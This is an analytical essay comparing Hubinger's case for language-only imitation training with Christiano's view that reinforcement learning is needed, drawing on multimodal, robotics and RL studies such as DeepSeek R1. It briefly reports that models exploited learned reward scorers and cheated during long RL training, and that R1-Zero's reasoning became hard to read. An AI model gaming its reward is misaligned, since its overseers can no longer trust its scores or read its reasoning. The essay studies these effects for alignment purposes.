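Even if video contains more information about the world than text does, developers still have to find a way to extract it. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he was surprised by how well simple prediction works for text. He had spent at least ten years trying to make it work for video, hoping that a system that could predict a video would learn that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently.

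Images and video are harder to predict than text because they have far more possible outcomes. DeepSeek V4 chooses from a vocabulary of 129,280 tokens, so it can give each one a probability. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values. The number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits, so no model can list a probability for each. A model also couldn't predict most of the details, since nothing in a video of a falling bottle determines where every drop will land. If it has to produce a single prediction, it gives a blurry average.

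LeCun's solution is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network turns each scene into a more abstract description, and another predicts the next description instead of the next image. The description can leave out details such as the individual drops while keeping the fall. Training has to prevent the first network from giving every scene the same description, which would make prediction trivial. LeCun says that AMI's models can already detect physically impossible events in video.

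He also says that a world model should predict what happens next "given an action that you imagine taking" (Brown University, 2026). A system could then plan by trying out actions in its model before taking any. This definition is stricter than the one in the Othello research, where a world model only had to represent the current board.

LeCun's account of these difficulties supports Hubinger's argument. A team that wants to keep its lead needs data it can learn from now, and LeCun says text has been much easier to use. He also makes an exception for coding and mathematics. He told Gamble that language models work so well there because reasoning in those fields is more or less manipulating symbols. He is sure that text alone will never produce human-level AI, but Hubinger's argument only requires a system good enough to help design the next one, and much of that work is coding and mathematics.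 They disagree most about planning, which LeCun thinks language models can't do reliably because they can't predict the consequences of their actions.

### How much text is left

Even if text is rich enough to train advanced AI, developers could run out of it. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that people have produced about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate accounts for the poor quality of much web text and for developers using the same text several times. They gave an 80% chance that developers would be training models on the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032.

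The date when the stock of text runs out depends on how developers balance model size against the amount of data. For a fixed amount of computation, they get the best model with around 20 tokens per parameter. But a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run afterwards, so companies often "overtrain", going well past that ratio. Villalobos and colleagues expected the stock to run out by 2027 if models were overtrained by a factor of 5, and by 2025 if the factor was 100. Meta overtrained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 by a factor of 10.

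DeepSeek V4's 32 trillion tokens are about a tenth of the central estimate of 300 trillion, so at least one leading developer had not reached the limit by April 2026. The estimate also covers only public text, and leaves out private messages and other records that companies would find hard to use legally. The forecast is more than two years old. An earlier version, from 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024, but the date was moved to about 2028 after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages could outperform books and papers and that models could reuse text without much harm. Elon Musk has nevertheless claimed that AI developers have exhausted all human data, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said the world has reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes that view.

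New web pages may add little human-written text, since AI now writes some of them. Pew Research Center has been trying to measure how many.

Villalobos and colleagues name three ways to continue once human-written text runs out: text written by AI, other kinds of data, and methods that let models learn more from each example. They expected developers to succeed with such approaches. A shortage of text would give companies a reason to train on images and video even if models learned more per token from text. The shortage would count against language-only training as a practical plan, but it would not show that language lacks the structure of high-level thought.

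### Adding images to a language model

If learning from images makes models think better, it should also improve their answers to questions that contain no images. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave the first prominent comparison, listing exam results with and without vision. Both versions scored the same on the bar exam (298 out of 400) and the law school admission test (163). With vision, GPT-4 did better on the quantitative part of the GRE, a graduate school admission exam (163 against 157), and on the AMC 12, a mathematics competition (60 against 48, out of 150). It did worse on the AMC 10, an easier competition in the same series (30 against 36).

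These results provide little evidence about learning from images. In the multiple-choice sections, the version without vision received a meaningless file name in place of each diagram, so some of its lower scores may come from missing information. The results do suggest that vision made no difference for law, at least. But they are old, and both versions were far weaker than current models.

Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, looked at how quickly models improve as they grow. They trained 457 models, most of them on images and text together from the start, and fitted the results to the formula

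L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that scaling cannot remove, and α and β describe how quickly the loss falls as the model and the data grow. A and B are constants. When developers use computation C in the best way, the loss falls roughly as C^−0.049, so ten times the computation lowers it by about 11%. The published exponent for GPT-3, which learned only from text, is almost the same, at −0.048.

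Shukor and colleagues didn't find the steeper curve one might expect if pictures let models learn about the world much faster. Their result is an average, and ten times the computation lowered the loss by about 13% on image captions and 9% on plain text. The comparison is limited because only 10% of their usual training data was pure text, they took GPT-3's exponent from another paper that used different data, and their models had at most about 4 billion parameters. They also measured prediction rather than reasoning, which could improve without much change in a model's average loss. Earlier work that *NaViL* (2025) summarises allowed for both synergy and competition between text, images and speech, so there is no general rule that adding another kind of data helps.

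### Kimi's visual training

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, contains the most direct claim that visual training improves performance on text. After training the model on text and images, the Kimi team used RL on tasks that required vision (counting objects, reading charts and solving science problems with diagrams), and the model's scores on text-only tests went up.

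| Test | Before visual RL | After visual RL |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects) | 84.7% | 86.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.3% | 86.4% |
| LongBench v2 (questions about long documents) | 56.7% | 58.9% |

The improvement of about two points on each test may have little to do with images, because the visual tasks also gave the model more practice at reasoning towards a correct answer. The comparison did not include a version that received the same amount of RL on text problems, which might have gained as much or more. GPQA-Diamond also has only 198 questions, so a gain of 2.1 points is about four more correct answers. The results do count against the worry that learning to use images would make a model worse at everything else.

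The team also tested when to introduce images, using three models trained on the same total amounts of text and images. The first trained on a mixture with 10% visual tokens from the start. The second trained only on text for the first half, then on a mixture with 20% visual tokens. The third trained only on text for the first 80%, then on equal amounts of text and images. Introducing images from the start gave the best results on visual reasoning (43.8, against 39.0 for the latest start) and slightly better ones on text knowledge (45.5 against 43.1), while text reasoning hardly changed (58.5 against 57.8). All three models trained on images, so the experiment doesn't show whether images helped with text.

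### Text-only and multimodal models in 2026

The Kimi report also compares K2.5 with two text-only reasoning models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Moonshot's own Kimi K2 Thinking.

| Test, in text | Kimi K2.5 (text and images) | Kimi K2 Thinking (text) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 96.1 | 94.5 | 93.1 |
| HMMT, February 2025 (competition mathematics) | 95.4 | 89.4 | 92.5 |
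| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 85.0 | 82.6 | 83.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 87.6 | 84.5 | 82.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text questions (expert knowledge) | 31.5 | 23.9 | 25.1 |

The multimodal model does better in every row. But it started from a nearly finished version of K2, which had been trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. It was then trained on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. The Kimi team also gave more weight to code in the new data and improved the reinforcement learning. Any of these changes could explain a few points. Moonshot also released K2.5 after K2 Thinking, and a company's newer models usually score higher whatever data they were trained on.

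DeepSeek continued to release text-only models, and its model card for V4 lists text as the only modality. The largest version, V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token, compared with 1.04 trillion and 32 billion for Kimi K2.5. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* confirms that the model takes text as input and recommends it for advanced reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. A separate, experimental version of the smaller V4 Flash accepts images.

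In the spring of 2026 DeepSeek, a leading developer, still thought it worthwhile to train its largest model for text alone. This is only weak evidence that images add nothing to reasoning. DeepSeek may have left them out to save money or effort, and its V4 differs from K2.5 in size, data and training methods, so comparing their scores could not isolate the effect of images. A model that accepts only text may also have learned indirectly from pictures, if its training data include captions or text written by a multimodal model.

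### Learning to see from text

Experiments in the other direction, on how text training affects vision, have been better controlled. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied how much a model's visual ability depends on the text it was trained on before it was given any images. They trained language models on text alone, then attached a vision encoder, a separate network that turns an image into numbers. They trained a small connector between the two on a million captioned images, then fine-tuned the system on 3.5 million examples, 2 million of which paired text with images.

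In one set of experiments, 16 models with 3 billion parameters were each trained on 30 billion tokens of a single kind of text, such as code, law, literature or writing about food. All of them then received the same visual training, so any difference between them came from the text. On tests of spatial understanding, counting and visual puzzles, the best models had been trained on code, mathematics, academic papers, or texts about art and food. Writing about food plausibly helped because it is full of colours, shapes and textures, but that doesn't explain why code helped, since it contains hardly any of these.

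When Han and colleagues then varied the mixture, more reasoning text kept improving visual performance until it made up about 75% of the data. Descriptions of the visual world helped at first but soon stopped making much difference. The best mixture, with about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description, scored 32.7% on average, and the worst in that search scored 30.7%. Because that gap is small and the researchers used a single random seed, the exact proportions may not mean much. The general trend is more convincing because it appeared with three vision encoders.

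The abilities that came from text mostly involved reasoning. Recognising small objects and reading words in an image depended more on the encoder and the visual fine-tuning. When the researchers removed the fine-tuning examples that trained perception, scores on charts and printed text fell most. Removing the reasoning examples lowered scores much less, presumably because the language model had already learned to reason.

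In another test, models explained their answers to visual questions, and a separate language model judged the explanations. Increasing the share of code in the training text from 0% to 100% raised the proportion of sound explanations from 4.5% to 9.5%, and the average explanation grew from about 8 words to 53. Most explanations were still unsound, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that code may have taught the models a long, step-by-step style as well as better reasoning.

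These results support Hubinger in a way he didn't mention. A model can learn to reason from text and then apply that ability to images it is trained on much later, so a team can start with text and add sight afterwards. Kimi's experiment suggests that adding images late reduces performance somewhat, but not by much. The Kimi team also found that text examples alone were enough to get K2.5 to use tools on images, and worked better than a mixture that included visual examples, though K2.5 had already learned from many images. None of this shows whether images would have improved the reasoning itself.

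### Visual puzzles as rows of digits

Some problems look visual but can be written as text without losing anything essential. The best-known example is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape, or to let each coloured block fall until it hits something.

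People see the grids as pictures, but the puzzle files store them as lists of numbers, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. Testers usually give language models those digits as text. A grid can have up to 30 rows of 30 cells, or 900 digits. Some patterns are harder to find in this format. A horizontal line of red cells becomes a run of identical digits, but the digits of a vertical line are spaced at intervals through the text. Most people would find the puzzles much harder in this form.

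In December 2024, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3, given the puzzles as text, had solved 75.7% of a partly private set, and 87.5% with far more computation. Scores have risen further since. Models can therefore solve many spatial puzzles presented as text, which would be surprising if spatial reasoning depended on visual input.

But OpenAI had also trained o3 on images, and the model may have used what it learned from them. R1, a text-only reasoning model that DeepSeek released a month later, solved only about 15% of the ARC-AGI puzzles. Images are only one possible reason for the difference, because OpenAI also used much more computation on each puzzle and included some ARC-AGI data in o3's training. The puzzles are also unusually easy to put into text because the grid contains everything that matters, while nobody has an equally complete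 way to write down a crowded street or the feel of a loose screw.

### Robots

Robots need a record of the commands that produced each movement, which neither text nor ordinary video contains. The usual approach is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs motor commands.

RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, shows how close robot control can come to language modelling. Its developers started with models that had learned from text and images on the web, then trained them further on robot data. They wrote each command as a string of eight whole numbers, specifying whether to stop, how far to move and turn the arm, and how far to close the gripper. The model predicted those numbers as it would predict words. In situations that the robot data had not covered, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor,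 which had not learned from the web in this way.

Motor control doesn't rule out a system that outputs only text, but speed is a problem. The largest version of RT-2 produced only one to three commands a second, too slow to catch a falling glass. A shortage of training data is a bigger problem. Gamble explains that the best data come from skilled people operating robots by remote control, so the supply depends on how many robots a company owns and how many hours its operators can work. The internet has far more video of people using their hands, but nobody has labelled it with the forces and movements involved. What a model learns on one robot arm also tends to need a lot of adjustment before it works on another.

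Companies are trying to get around this. Generalist, a robotics company, trains on roughly 500,000 hours of data from devices that people wear during everyday tasks. That is about as long as 30 four-year-olds have been awake, combined. Another company, 1X, trains a model on internet video and then on first-person footage. A second model converts the first model's predictions into movements.

Robotics groups tend to test their own machines on their own tasks, so success rates in one laboratory are a poor guide to results in another. LeCun instead points out that there are no domestic robots that can do what a 10-year-old can, and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere without help. Hubinger was right to concede fine motor control, but RT-2 gives some support to the idea that robots can come later, because a model already trained on web data was a better starting point for controlling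 one.

### Working through a screen

Using office software, which Hubinger didn't discuss, has become a much more important test of what a system can do without sight. Most programs' interfaces are designed for people who look at a screen and click on things.

OSWorld is a widely used test in which a model has to complete tasks on a real desktop, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. *Kimi K2.5* gives the following success rates on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version, and on WebArena, which has tasks on websites.

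| Model | OSWorld-Verified | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% | 63.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.3% | 58.9% |
| OpenAI's Operator | 42.9% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 38.1% | 26.4% |

Kimi K2.5 worked only by clicking and typing. The OSWorld paper reports that people completed about 72% of the original tasks, so the best models were already fairly close in February 2026, and newer ones have probably improved on these scores. All four models in the table can process images, but this isn't enough to do well. In the Kimi team's own tests of two other multimodal models, GPT-5.2 scored only 8.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 20.7%, though both are excellent at mathematics and science. Those low scores may partly reflect how the team set up the test, but they also suggest that a model needs practice at using a screen as well as the ability to see it.

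A text-only model can do many computer tasks without seeing the screen, by typing commands, writing programs that edit a spreadsheet directly, or reading a web page's underlying code. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, the text-only DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 46.4% and Kimi K2.5, which was also trained on images, scored 50.8%. Some of that small gap probably comes from training differences unrelated to images. Programmers and AI researchers do much of their work through commands and code, so a system meant to help them loses less from lacking vision than one meant to help an architect or a radiologist.

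A language-only model is at some disadvantage in research, because researchers read graphs, sketch diagrams and notice when a plot looks wrong. A program can turn most graphs back into numbers, but somebody has to think of doing so. Adding an image encoder to a finished language model is cheap, so a company has little reason to accept even this disadvantage. Hubinger's wider definition of language would also allow the encoder.

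Leaving out robot data still seems harmless for a system whose main job is to help design its successor, but much less so by Hubinger's May 2020 test, which concerned the main economic uses of AGI. Factories, hospitals, farms and building sites make up a large part of the economy, and a company that could automate physical work might earn enough to outspend a rival whose systems only advise people. Hubinger's argument then depends on how soon those advisory systems can help build robots that do physical work.

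## Whether predicting text is enough or reinforcement learning is needed

Paul Christiano's objection of December 2019 was about maximising the "log prob of some naturally occurring data or human demonstrations", which need not be text. It therefore applies equally to a model trained only to predict text and to one trained only to predict a mix of text, photographs, video and robot commands.

His phrase covers two kinds of training. Base models learn from naturally occurring data, which are texts that people wrote for their own reasons, such as web pages. Demonstrations are answers that people write for a model to copy. The assisted human's answers in imitative amplification are demonstrations, so Christiano was doubting both the language model and Hubinger's method for improving it.

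He didn't give his reasons in the comment, but one weakness of training a model to copy people is that a model that gets a crucial token wrong can have a lower loss than one that writes working programs. For example, a person might write a working program of 200 tokens. One model gives 199 of those tokens a probability of 0.9 each, but gives the last one, a crucial plus sign, only 0.01. Its loss is about 37 bits, though it would almost certainly get the sign wrong. A second model would write a working program in a different style, and it gives each of the person's tokens a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 200 bits. A reward for passing tests would favour the second model despite its higher loss.

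### Why Hubinger's replies keep the same optimum

Hubinger agreed with Christiano's doubt but thought active learning might be good enough without a full RL objective. He later suggested weighting important examples more heavily. HCH remains the optimum under both proposals.

To see why the optimum survives, take one question x. Let q be the probabilities with which the assisted human gives each possible answer, and p the model's probabilities. The model's average loss on the question is

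average loss = H(q) + D(q‖p)

H(q) measures how unpredictable the human's answers are, and training can't change it. D(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss that the model pays for having the wrong probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q match. If each question has a weight w(x), the total becomes

L = Σ w(x) [ H(qₓ) + D(qₓ‖pₓ) ]

If every weight is positive, L is lowest when D is zero for every question, so the perfect model is the same whatever the weights are. Active learning works in much the same way, because asking a question more often effectively gives it more weight. This changes which models are optimal only if developers never ask some questions, since a model could then answer those in any way without raising its loss.

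The gain in efficiency could be large. Suppose a team can afford 100,000 human answers, and only 1% of its questions need serious thought. Random selection would produce 1,000 answers to hard questions. If the team chose hard questions half the time, it would get 50,000.

A model trained on weighted examples still learns to imitate people exactly only if the weights depend on the question or the text so far, not on the quality of the answer. Suppose people answer a question correctly half the time, and developers give correct answers three times the weight of wrong ones. The model with the lowest loss then answers correctly 75% of the time. If wrong answers get no weight, the best model is always right. These models are more useful than an exact imitation, but they no longer match what people would have said.

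Weighting answers by quality is close to RL. In the simplest version of RL, a correct output earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so each update makes the model's correct outputs more likely and ignores the wrong ones. This is weighted imitation in which the model imitates its own correct outputs. Hubinger's replies therefore keep the optimum by giving up the information about which answers were right, which is what makes RL powerful.

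### An agent that answers questions

Christiano also doubted that amplification and debate needed to rely on language-only training, since developers could train an agent and a question-answerer jointly so that they improve together, as discussed under *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*.

He preferred this to training the agent first and teaching it to answer questions later. A question-answerer trained separately couldn't use the patterns the agent had found in its main task, so its answers would be less intelligent than the agent's behaviour. People who relied on those answers to supervise the agent would struggle to write a good reward or specify which behaviour would be catastrophic.

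In the discussion of AlphaStar, a sceptic thought that developers could not take the process that produced it, mix in tasks from a completely different domain and expect it to work. The reply was that even this would probably slow training by less than a factor of ten, and that the questions would in any case be about StarCraft. Explaining how to counter a strategy, or why the agent had deployed a certain unit, would draw on the same concepts as playing well. The sceptic added that if mixing in tasks did slow training too much, retraining a finished agent would probably fail for the same reason, leaving no competitive route to safety.

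Language models removed part of this problem. Developers mostly trained them on text first and used RL afterwards, which is closer to Kokotajlo's second plan than to Christiano's joint training. But a model trained on text can already answer questions when RL begins, and its actions are also text, so one network can serve as both agent and question-answerer.

### The limits that GPT-3's developers expected

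OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), appeared in the same month as Hubinger's overview. GPT-3 was the strongest demonstration at the time of what prediction could achieve, but the paper said that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits", if it had not already.

They gave three reasons. The first was that the training objective "weights every token equally", regardless of which ones matter, a problem that Hubinger's weights might reduce. The second was that a useful system, such as a virtual assistant, may be better thought of as taking actions towards a goal than as making predictions. This is closer to Christiano's objection, and no choice of weights would address it. The third was that a model trained on text has no experience of video or the physical world.

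"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" suggests learning the objective from people (as Ziegler and colleagues had done in 2019), fine-tuning with RL, or adding images. OpenAI had not tested these ideas on GPT-3. Developers later tried all three, but the clearest public test of RL on a text-trained model came from DeepSeek, almost five years after the paper.

### Rewards that a program can check

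DeepSeek released R1 and its experimental predecessor, R1-Zero, in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how they trained R1-Zero. They started with DeepSeek-V3 Base, a model trained on text, and applied reinforcement learning without first showing the model any worked solutions. Each training round had five steps.

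1. The researchers put a problem into a template that asked for reasoning first and an answer second. It didn't tell the model how to reason.
2. The model wrote 16 attempts at the problem.
3. A program checked each attempt. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one, and in programming it ran the code on a set of tests. A second reward of equal weight went to attempts that followed the format.
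4. The researchers compared each attempt's reward with those of the other 15.
5. They adjusted the model to make better-than-average attempts more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely, with limits on how far it could move in one update.

The comparison in step 4 gives each attempt an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and all follow the format, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect than a common one. This method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), doesn't need a second network to estimate how well the model should have done, because it compares each attempt with the others.

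The model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per training step, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. Its average score on the 2024 AIME, a demanding mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised the score to 86.7%. Guo and colleagues report that both scores are well above the average for human competitors.

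The model also began to write much longer solutions, with hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning. It checked its work, went back over earlier steps and tried other methods. At one point in training, it suddenly started using "wait" much more often when it reconsidered a step. Nobody had given it examples of this behaviour during RL, although people often change their minds in text on the internet.

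R1-Zero is good evidence for Christiano's side of the dispute. The researchers changed only the objective and the problems, kept everything in text, and got about five times as many correct answers. Some of that gain may have come from learning to use the template, since base models often reply in the wrong format when they have no examples to follow, but formatting is unlikely to account for most of it.

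Guo and colleagues justify their approach with an argument directly opposed to Hubinger's. They argue that a model trained to copy human reasoning can do no better than its examples and won't explore ways of reasoning that people don't use. But they also conclude that base models already have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, and that hard problems, a reliable checker and enough computation can bring it out. If so, training on prediction had already produced much of the model's capacity for reasoning before RL started.

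### Where checkable rewards run out

Reinforcement learning needs a reward that the model can't easily cheat. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* contrasts mathematics and code, where a program can verify the answer, with people's preferences about text, which are subjective. Guo and colleagues did not use neural networks to score reasoning problems because they had found that models learn to exploit such scorers during long training. They did need a learned reward to make R1 more helpful in ordinary conversation, but they used it only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step training stage because longer training with it encouraged cheating.

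Speed was another limit. Software engineering tests took so long to run that the researchers did little RL on those tasks, and R1 improved only slightly on them compared with DeepSeek-V3. Hubinger had warned in 2020 that RL would be resource-intensive in complicated environments. This was still true for R1, and RL took few resources only where a program could check an answer quickly.

R1-Zero also had faults that its reward did not cover. The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes solutions that were hard to read and switched between languages. To fix this, the researchers started R1's training with thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, then alternated between RL and further imitation. The last stage combined checkable rewards with learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, which partly answers the question about AlphaStar.

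| Test | R1-Zero | R1 before its last stage | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general helpfulness) | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The last stage made R1 much more helpful without making it worse at mathematics or science. R1-Zero still did better at science, so some part of R1's longer training may have hurt its performance there. The table supports the guess that one network can learn both to solve problems and to answer people with little loss of ability. It doesn't show whether the model's answers reveal all the information it has learned, which Christiano's plan also required.

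R1 had a large effect on research. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher who called it "quite influential", and over the next year many groups trained smaller models in similar ways. Some also asked whether these models were learning anything new from RL.

### One try or a hundred

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent tries (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), even though it usually fails and so looks unable to solve it. Researchers use pass@k to measure the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k tries.

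Reinforcement learning (RL) can raise a model's score with one try per problem while lowering its score with 100. Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each 2% of the time. After RL, the model solves the first 60% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score with one try rises from 2% to 30%. With 100 tries, where one success is enough to solve a problem, its expected score falls from 87% to 50%.

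Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained by RL. The RL-trained versions scored higher on every mathematics test with one try per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On one test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 tries. In their own training run, the model's average score with one try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems it could solve in 256 tries fell.

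Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries. To check, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On a test of school mathematics, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6, leaving aside one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. These samples are small, but the researchers found the same crossover in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test.

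They also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that it was already fairly likely to write them. This check covered only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model, so it adds little to the main result.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the RL methods they tested made models find their existing solutions more reliably but did not teach them new ways to reason. If that is right, it supports Hubinger's first premise, because the base model would have learned the reasoning from prediction. It gives much less support to his fourth premise, about efficiency, because a company would have to pay for 100 tries each time and someone would have to work out which one was right. A program can check the answers in mathematics and code, but those are also the subjects where RL works best.

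The same study found that imitation can expand what a model can solve. A model trained to copy R1's solutions did better than its own base model at every number of tries. This resembles step 4 of amplification, in which a model copies a stronger question-answerer. But R1 was a much larger model and had gone through RL, so the result shows that imitation can pass an ability on, but not whether the teacher could have acquired it through imitation alone.

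### Better answers from an untrained base model

If RL mainly makes a model's best solutions more frequent, developers might be able to get the same effect without changing the model. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to do this by changing how they drew answers from it. If p is the probability that the base model gives to a whole answer, they aimed to draw answers in proportion to

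p^α, with α = 4

so that an answer twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. They call this power sampling.

A common shortcut is to lower the temperature, which sharpens the probabilities of each token separately, but the results can be very different. Suppose a solution can start in two ways. The first start leads to only one complete solution, with a probability of 0.4. The second leads to two, with probabilities of 0.3 each, for a total of 0.6. Power sampling chooses the first start, which leads to the most probable complete solution, 61% of the time. Low-temperature sampling chooses it 16% of the time, because it uses only the totals of 0.4 and 0.6. Karan and Du think this matters for reasoning because a single high-probability early step can lead a model into a line of reasoning that fails.

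Nobody can compute p^α for every possible answer, so the method approximates it. The model writes part of an answer, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything after that point. A rule then tends to keep whichever version has the higher probability under the base model, though it sometimes keeps the other to avoid getting stuck. The method repeats this ten times before extending the answer by another 192 tokens, and it never uses feedback on whether the answer is correct.

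The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Karan and Du compared it with a version trained by RL on mathematics problems.

| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
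| After RL on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling nearly matched RL in mathematics and beat it in programming, which the RL training had not covered. Lowering the temperature alone produced about two-thirds of RL's gain in mathematics, so comparisons with ordinary sampling can overstate RL's benefit. Power sampling also kept more variety than RL, and it solved more mathematics problems whenever both had more than one try.

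Their other results are less persuasive. With Phi-3.5-mini, power sampling scored 73.2% in programming and the RL version only 13.4%. But RL had barely improved the model's mathematics and had made its programming worse, so the RL version was a weak baseline. Phi-3.5-mini was also instruction-tuned, so it was not strictly a base model.

This is the best evidence that Christiano underestimated prediction, because the method needs no reward, no checker and no further training. Its main drawback is that it generates many more tokens than ordinary sampling, almost nine times as many for answers averaging 679 tokens. That multiple grows in proportion to the length of the answer, so with the same settings a 10,000-token solution would need about 130 times as many. R1-Zero's solutions could run to 65,536 tokens by the end of its training. Karan and Du limited theirs to 3,072 and tested only small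 models, so they did not show that sampling could produce an improvement close to R1-Zero's.

A follow-up, *Finetuning with Sampling: SFT Learns Better Than You Think* (2026), makes a similar claim for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the standard form of training by imitation.

### Problems that every attempt gets wrong

GRPO works poorly on very hard problems. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. When a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem, only about one in 600 groups of 16 attempts will include a success. The problems from which the model has most to learn therefore produce almost no signal. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is why ordinary RL seldom takes a model beyond what it could already do.

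Their remedy is to train the model on a few worked solutions before RL. They first let it try each problem up to 256 times and sort the problems by how soon it succeeds. They then choose 10 problems it can only just solve and 10 slightly out of reach. A teacher model writes solutions to these 20, and the student learns to imitate them. Ordinary RL follows, on problems chosen so that some are hard but enough are solvable. The process runs three times, with new measurements at the start of each round.

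Cai and colleagues tested this on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On average, the share of problems the models could solve in 256 tries rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The drop agrees with Yue's finding, but the rise suggests that the finding reflects a limit of a common way of doing RL rather than of RL in general.

Some of the new ability may have come from the teacher rather than from RL. The sixty worked solutions can't contain the answers to hundreds of test problems, but they could introduce useful habits, since the researchers asked the teacher to reflect on its work and explore several approaches. Three of the five "base" models had also already received further training, so they were not base models in the strict sense.

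Cai and colleagues cite other work in which longer and more carefully controlled RL, without a teacher, expanded the set of problems a model could solve. The best-known example is ProRL, a 2025 project at NVIDIA. Cai and colleagues also cite studies in which researchers judged RL more favourably after checking whether a model's reasoning was correct as well as its final answer.

Longer RL training could produce something new by making rare tricks common enough to combine. Suppose a hard problem needs two tricks, and the base model uses each one in 1% of its tries. It will use both about once in 10,000 tries, which is too rare for RL to learn from. But if easier problems need only one of the tricks, RL can make each of them common by training on those problems. Once the model uses each trick half the time, it will solve the hard problem in about a quarter of its tries. Both tricks came from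 the base model, but in practice nobody could have got that success rate from it.

The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so in a sense any solution is already in the base model. The number of tries needed to find it matters more. Many school and competition problems seem to take a few hundred tries at most, which is a real achievement for prediction. On harder problems, prediction alone is of little use to a team racing to build advanced AI, but a model trained with RL may learn to solve some of them by building on easier ones.

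Karan and Du describe RL as the dominant way to improve reasoning in language models, and Christiano has so far been right on the narrow question of what developers would need to compete. Hubinger's alternative has not been tested as seriously. None of these studies compared two copies of a model trained on the same budget, one by RL and the other on human answers selected by active learning. Such a comparison might still favour RL by a wide margin, because checking millions of attempts with a program costs much less than paying people to write a fraction as many solutions.

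### What rewards do to the optimum

Hubinger wanted to keep imitation because it allowed him to predict what a perfectly trained model would do. If the only objective is to earn a reward for correct answers, every model that always answers correctly is optimal, whatever reasoning it writes before the answer. R1-Zero's mixing of languages is a mild example of this freedom, since its reward didn't depend on whether anyone could read the reasoning. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language and found that this made the model slightly worse at solving problems.

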